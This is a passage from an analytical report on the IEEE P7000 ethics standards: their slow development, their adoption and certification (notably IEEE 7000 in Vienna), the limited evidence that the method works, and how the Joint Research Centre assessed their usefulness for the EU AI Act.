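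The *Operating Procedures* of the IEEE P1076 Working Group, which is responsible for the hardware description language VHDL, allow "normally 48 months" from authorization to approval. The P7000 median is a year longer. Many ordinary projects also overrun, so the difference does not prove Lewis's point.

Judging by the two longest cases, P7003 and P7012, staffing mattered at least as much. Both projects changed chairs and struggled to find the people they needed. This can happen in any volunteer project, but the subject may have made it worse. P7013 lost all three of its officers because of a dispute over the standard's scope, and volunteers have good reason to leave after a year of arguing over definitions.

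The guide also ran late. Lewis hoped to have an online version by May 2023 and to complete the activity by June 2024, using volunteers and no extra funding. IEEE's page still lists the guide as a future product of the activity. Some advice does exist, since IEEE SA's *Developing Socio-Technical Standards* refers to a ten-step process for preparing a proposal.

### The case for slow consensus

Some of the slowness was deliberate. IEEE SA concedes that people from different professions find it harder to agree, but argues that their input produces a more complete standard. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee presents IEEE as a neutral and inclusive platform, independent of governments. Koene and colleagues wrote that everyone's voice in the P7003 group counted equally, whatever organisation they came from.

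This is a serious defence, because nobody elected IEEE to decide what ethical technology is and its standards need some other claim to authority. Spiekermann's first draft of IEEE 7000 existed in 2017. The version IEEE published four years later had been through three ballots, and people who objected had received a reply. A company or regulator that had no part in the work therefore has more reason to trust the published version than the 2017 draft.

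Spiekermann describes the P7000 participants as "self-selected", from Europe, the Middle East, the United States, Australia and Latin America. The P7003 group was writing a standard on bias. In early 2018, 17 of its 39 participants who gave a location were in the United States or Britain, and only one was in Africa. Koene and colleagues acknowledged a strong bias towards North America and Western Europe. The P7014 group called its efforts at inclusion "a work in progress".

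The defence also applies only to time the groups spent hearing and answering people. It works well for the last year of IEEE 7000, when members were replying to comments, but is much weaker for P7003 in 2020, when several chapters still needed someone to write them.

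## Who uses the standards, and what is known of the results?

The clearest evidence of use is for IEEE 7000, and much of it comes from Vienna, where Sarah Spiekermann teaches. ISO and IEC adopted the standard in 2022, Austrian Standards has certified dozens of people in its method, and an Austrian consultancy has applied it to a business system. The tests of whether the method works come from people who created or teach it. Researchers at the European Commission recommended three standards in the series as material for the EU's AI Act, but as of October 2026 none of them gave companies a legal presumption of compliance.

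### Adoption by other standards bodies

In November 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEEE 7000 as an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. According to its foreword, they used a fast-track procedure for adopting standards that IEEE has already finished. The vote on the final draft ran from 20 May to 7 October 2022, which is quick because IEEE had already drafted and debated the standard.

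National bodies then republished the text. The Danish edition, Dansk Standard's *System- og softwareudvikling* (2022), came out the same month, and the British edition followed on 31 May 2023. In the British foreword, the UK committee on software and systems engineering described the ISO/IEC/IEEE text as professionally produced but had "reservations about its usefulness as a standalone item". The committee thought it difficult to treat the ethics of a design separately from the rest of the work, which ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 already covered. Its members had not had an opportunity to make technical comments. They also urged caution because the standard "has not been widely used internationally".

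The committee gave no figures, and it may have disliked a procedure that excluded it. But the British Standards Institution sells the document, so it had little reason to understate the document's popularity. The foreword appeared only twenty months after IEEE published the standard, and use may have grown since.

### Certification

In July 2024 Austria's national standards body, Austrian Standards, began certifying people as "Value-based Engineering Ambassadors". Value-Based Engineering is Spiekermann and her colleagues' name for the design method built around IEEE 7000. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Austrian Standards receives award for Digital Humanism*, the certificate draws on the international edition of IEEE 7000 and on parts of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

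The scheme's rules limit it to the competence of individuals (Austrian Standards, 2024). A holder has shown that they understand the method, but their employer may never have used it on a product. WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports 43 certified professionals within nine months of the launch, and over 250 master's students who have learned the method since 2021. WU Vienna is Spiekermann's university and presents the figures as a success. Forty-three is a respectable start for a new, specialised qualification from one national body, but it is a small number for an international standard.

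IEEE's own programme, CertifAIEd, assesses AI products, systems and services against criteria for accountability, transparency and bias that IEEE completed in December 2019. According to *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), an assessment begins with an analysis of a product's possible harms and benefits, which determines which criteria apply. The organisation then documents a "Case for Ethics", and assessors can recommend improvements instead of just giving a pass or fail.

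CertifAIEd is related to the P7000 series but separate from it. When IEEE (2021) launched IEEE 7000, it said the standard "complements" the certification criteria. The transparency criteria predate the approved IEEE 7001 by two years, and the bias criteria predate the approved IEEE 7003 by five. A company can therefore earn a CertifAIEd certificate without following any P7000 standard, so the number of certificates would be a poor measure of how widely the series is used.

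Soler Garrido and colleagues also found the 2019 criteria vague in places. The transparency criteria used words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and the results could depend heavily on the individual assessor. The reviewers thought IEEE's later material for the programme might solve some of these problems.

### Organisations that have used the standards

The most specific company account comes from msg Plaut, an Austrian IT consultancy. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, describes a project for Austria's largest private provider of educational services, which offers coaching, training and apprenticeships. The two companies are developing a new system for running the provider's business, with a built-in AI assistant. They expected ethical problems from the start, so msg Plaut held a series of workshops using IEEE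 7000.

Schröder says the workshops helped the team spot risks and blind spots early and question the business model behind the project, and that they built trust with the client's works council, which represents its employees. The client valued them as a place to talk openly about its "concerns, worries, and wishes". This benefit is plausible, especially for staff who are about to receive an AI assistant they did not ask for. But Schröder gives no example of a risk the team found or a feature it changed, and the system was still in development. msg Plaut also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it presents itself as a leader in digital humanism (the movement to design technology around human needs) and is preparing its second book on it.

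The City of Vienna announced in October 2024 that it would use Value-Based Engineering, according to the encyclopedia entry *Value-based engineering*. Meetup's *Digital humanism in practice* (2024) had already advertised a talk on the method's use at the city, at an event at WU Vienna that June. A city government would be an important user because it runs services that residents cannot easily avoid. But the announcement is only a statement of intent, and a finished Value Register for a city service, open to residents, would be better evidence.

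WU Vienna also counts a UNICEF project for young people in Africa among the method's successes. The project won a Living Standards Award in 2023.

There were enough business users by January 2025 for the magazine IEEE Software to publish interviews about the standard. Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann (2025), in *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements*, cover both its construction and its "early adoption", a telling phrase more than three years after publication. (IEEE Software's *Insights* page credits the article to Bärbel Bohr alone. Pautasso and Zimmermann handle submissions to that part of the magazine, and Zimmermann also co-wrote the adaptation of IEEE 7000 for agile teams.)

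All these examples concern IEEE 7000. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the transparency standard with invented products, although researchers have used the standard's definition of transparency. Companies have had less than two years to adopt the bias standard.

IEEE 7012, on machine-readable privacy terms, is newer still. A single company can assess its own robot for transparency, but 7012 needs many users and websites to adopt it at once, a difficulty the other standards don't have. Searls, the working group's chair, sees an opportunity in the Digital Omnibus, an EU proposal to amend data law. Its draft Article 88b deals with machine-readable privacy choices, and Searls argues that it should cover contracts as well as consent. He is an advocate for the standard arguing for a change to the proposal, so his argument is not evidence that legislators intend to use 7012.

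### Does the method help?

In the press release IEEE issued on the day it published the standard, Spiekermann said that test users of the method had identified "ten issues per person involved in the project". She called this a "massive improvement" on the technical roadmap processes that companies currently use to plan products, and said it could lead to "exponential innovation".

The press release does not state how many testers there were, what they were designing or how many issues the usual process would have produced. Without that last number, readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. It is also unclear whether an issue raised by two people was counted twice.

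Bednar and Spiekermann's case studies with master's students, such as the one on the courier app, are more informative. They show that people without long professional experience can use the questions from moral philosophy to produce a broad list of concerns.

These results do not show that the products would be better. The students planned on paper, with no budget and no manager pressing them to launch. Counting ideas also gives a trivial worry the same weight as a serious one. And a team could do well in such a study and then ignore its own findings.

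Both researchers had a stake in the result. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and chairs the institute that teaches the method. Her publisher advertises her book on the method as "the only available guide" to compliance with IEEE 7000. Kathrin Bednar wrote her doctoral dissertation on the method (Bednar (2023), in *Values*), and the method's website hosts the dissertation. Inventors often test their methods first, and this does not make the findings wrong, but someone else should repeat the studies.

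There is also little evidence that the method works better than a simple list of principles. Spiekermann (2021) argues that working through lists of values is not enough to design a good system. The fashion-shop comparison does not firmly support this claim, since it did not isolate the effect of the list.

A convincing test would randomly assign similar engineering teams to IEEE 7000 or to an ordinary risk workshop of the same length. Outside judges would rate the issues the teams found, without knowing which method each team had used. Researchers would then follow the products into use and record how much time each method took.

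### Why the EU AI Act needs standards

Recognition by regulators could matter far more than any of these individual uses. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including some that employers use for hiring, but leaves the technical detail to standards, as EU product law usually does. For example, it requires these systems to keep records but doesn't specify how to build the log.

The Commission asks the European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. When it accepts one and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes *harmonised*, and companies that follow it are presumed to meet the matching requirements. A company can use IEEE 7001 to design its logs, but it gets no such presumption and has to show that it complies in another way.

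Long-standing agreements help CEN and CENELEC adopt work from ISO and IEC. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, recommended this in a later brief as a way to save time. IEEE 7000 could take that route because it is now also an ISO and IEC standard. The other P7000 standards would need a separate arrangement.

### The Commission researchers' verdict

Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre compared eight IEEE documents, four of them from the P7000 series, with the proposed Act. Two experts reviewed each document independently and then agreed on scores. A score of 1 means the document fully covers a requirement in the right amount of detail. The review does not represent the Commission's official position, and it covers the content of the standards, not the results when companies use them. It is still the most independent detailed assessment discussed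 here.

| Requirement in the Act | 7000 | 7001 (draft) | 7003 (draft) | 7010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 0.56 | – | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Data and data governance | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | – |
| Record-keeping | – | 0.75 | – | – |
| Transparency and information for users | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 | – |
| Human oversight | – | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | – | – | 0.12 | – |
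| Quality management | – | – | – | 0.12 |

A dash means the experts did not score the requirement because the document contained little about it. They warned readers not to rely on the numbers alone.

They considered IEEE 7000 mature and wrote that it had "already seen adoption in practice", but named no adopters. They liked that it turns ethical concerns into product requirements that an assessor can trace. By comparison, ISO's guidance on AI risk mainly covers risks to the organisation itself and contains few provisions that anyone could check. However, IEEE 7000 concentrates on the early stages of design, while the Act requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life. It also leaves the choice of values to the team, so a company could follow it correctly and still neglect some of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that concern the EU. AI developers would also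 need more technical help. According to its own summary, the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy.

**IEEE 7001** received the highest score of the four, for record-keeping. The experts knew of few other standards that explained how to log an AI system's decisions and internal events. They were more doubtful about its upper levels of transparency, which require a system to explain itself, because they thought that techniques for producing such explanations were still immature and that the Act did not require them. Words such as "detailed" and "appropriate" also left room for assessors to disagree, although the standard's levels are meant to be testable. The draft included little about how a person could intervene in a system's operation, which is an essential part of human oversight.

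**IEEE 7003** received the experts' strongest recommendation, even though they saw an unfinished draft from January 2022. They said European standards writers should treat it as a "priority reference" on bias. The draft covered the whole life of a system and gave practical advice on datasets, such as how to look for features that stand in for a protected characteristic. Its sections on fairness metrics and on separating justified from unjustified bias still needed work. The nearest ISO and IEC equivalent was "little more than an outline" at the time.

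This is the clearest case in which IEEE may have lost influence by being slow. It had a head start on a subject regulators cared about, but did not publish the finished standard until January 2025. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver their own standards that April.

**IEEE 7010** seemed the least useful of the four for the Act. Its indicators can show how a population's wellbeing changes as AI spreads, but are less suited to finding a fault in one product. The experts thought its open-ended questions might still help a company notice harms that a more direct risk assessment had missed.

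Overall, they encouraged European standards writers to look for ways to use IEEE's work, and singled out 7000, 7001 and 7003 as highly valuable.

### Where the European work stands

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Most of these rules now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

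*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, was published in October 2026. It covers quality management, a subject on which the Joint Research Centre had found almost nothing to use in the P7000 standards. CEN and CENELEC had not yet finished the standards on subjects where IEEE scored well, such as record-keeping and bias, so some of IEEE's material could still be used in them.

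A recent proposal might make that easier. In October 2026 the Commission proposed letting other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council must still approve the change. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. IEEE's median of five years does not look unusually slow compared with the current European average, although the IEEE and European figures may not cover the same stages.

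The European process has also drawn criticism for a lack of openness. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). IEEE offers some openness here, since the minutes of several P7000 groups are public, including parts that are embarrassing.

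### Influence without a citation

Supporters of the series can fairly argue that named users and certificates miss much of a standard's influence. Companies don't have to announce that they follow a voluntary standard, and some may prefer not to publish a list of the harms their products could cause. Some of the 250 students who learned the method at WU Vienna have probably taken it into jobs where their colleagues don't know IEEE 7000. Software teams can also use Zimmermann and colleagues' template for ethical requirements without reading the standard that inspired it.

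Ideas can also pass from one standard to another. Soler Garrido and colleagues suggested that European standards writers might select useful passages from IEEE documents instead of adopting the documents whole. If they did so with the logging rules in IEEE 7001, thousands of companies could follow those rules as part of a European standard.

Researchers could check some of this by comparing the European drafts with IEEE 7001 and 7003, or by asking former students what they do differently at work. Similarities between the texts would not by themselves show influence, because IEEE 7000 itself borrowed from value sensitive design and an existing ISO standard, and a European committee could have used the same sources. For now, the objection is a good reason not to treat visible uptake as the series' whole influence, but it does not show how large the rest might be.
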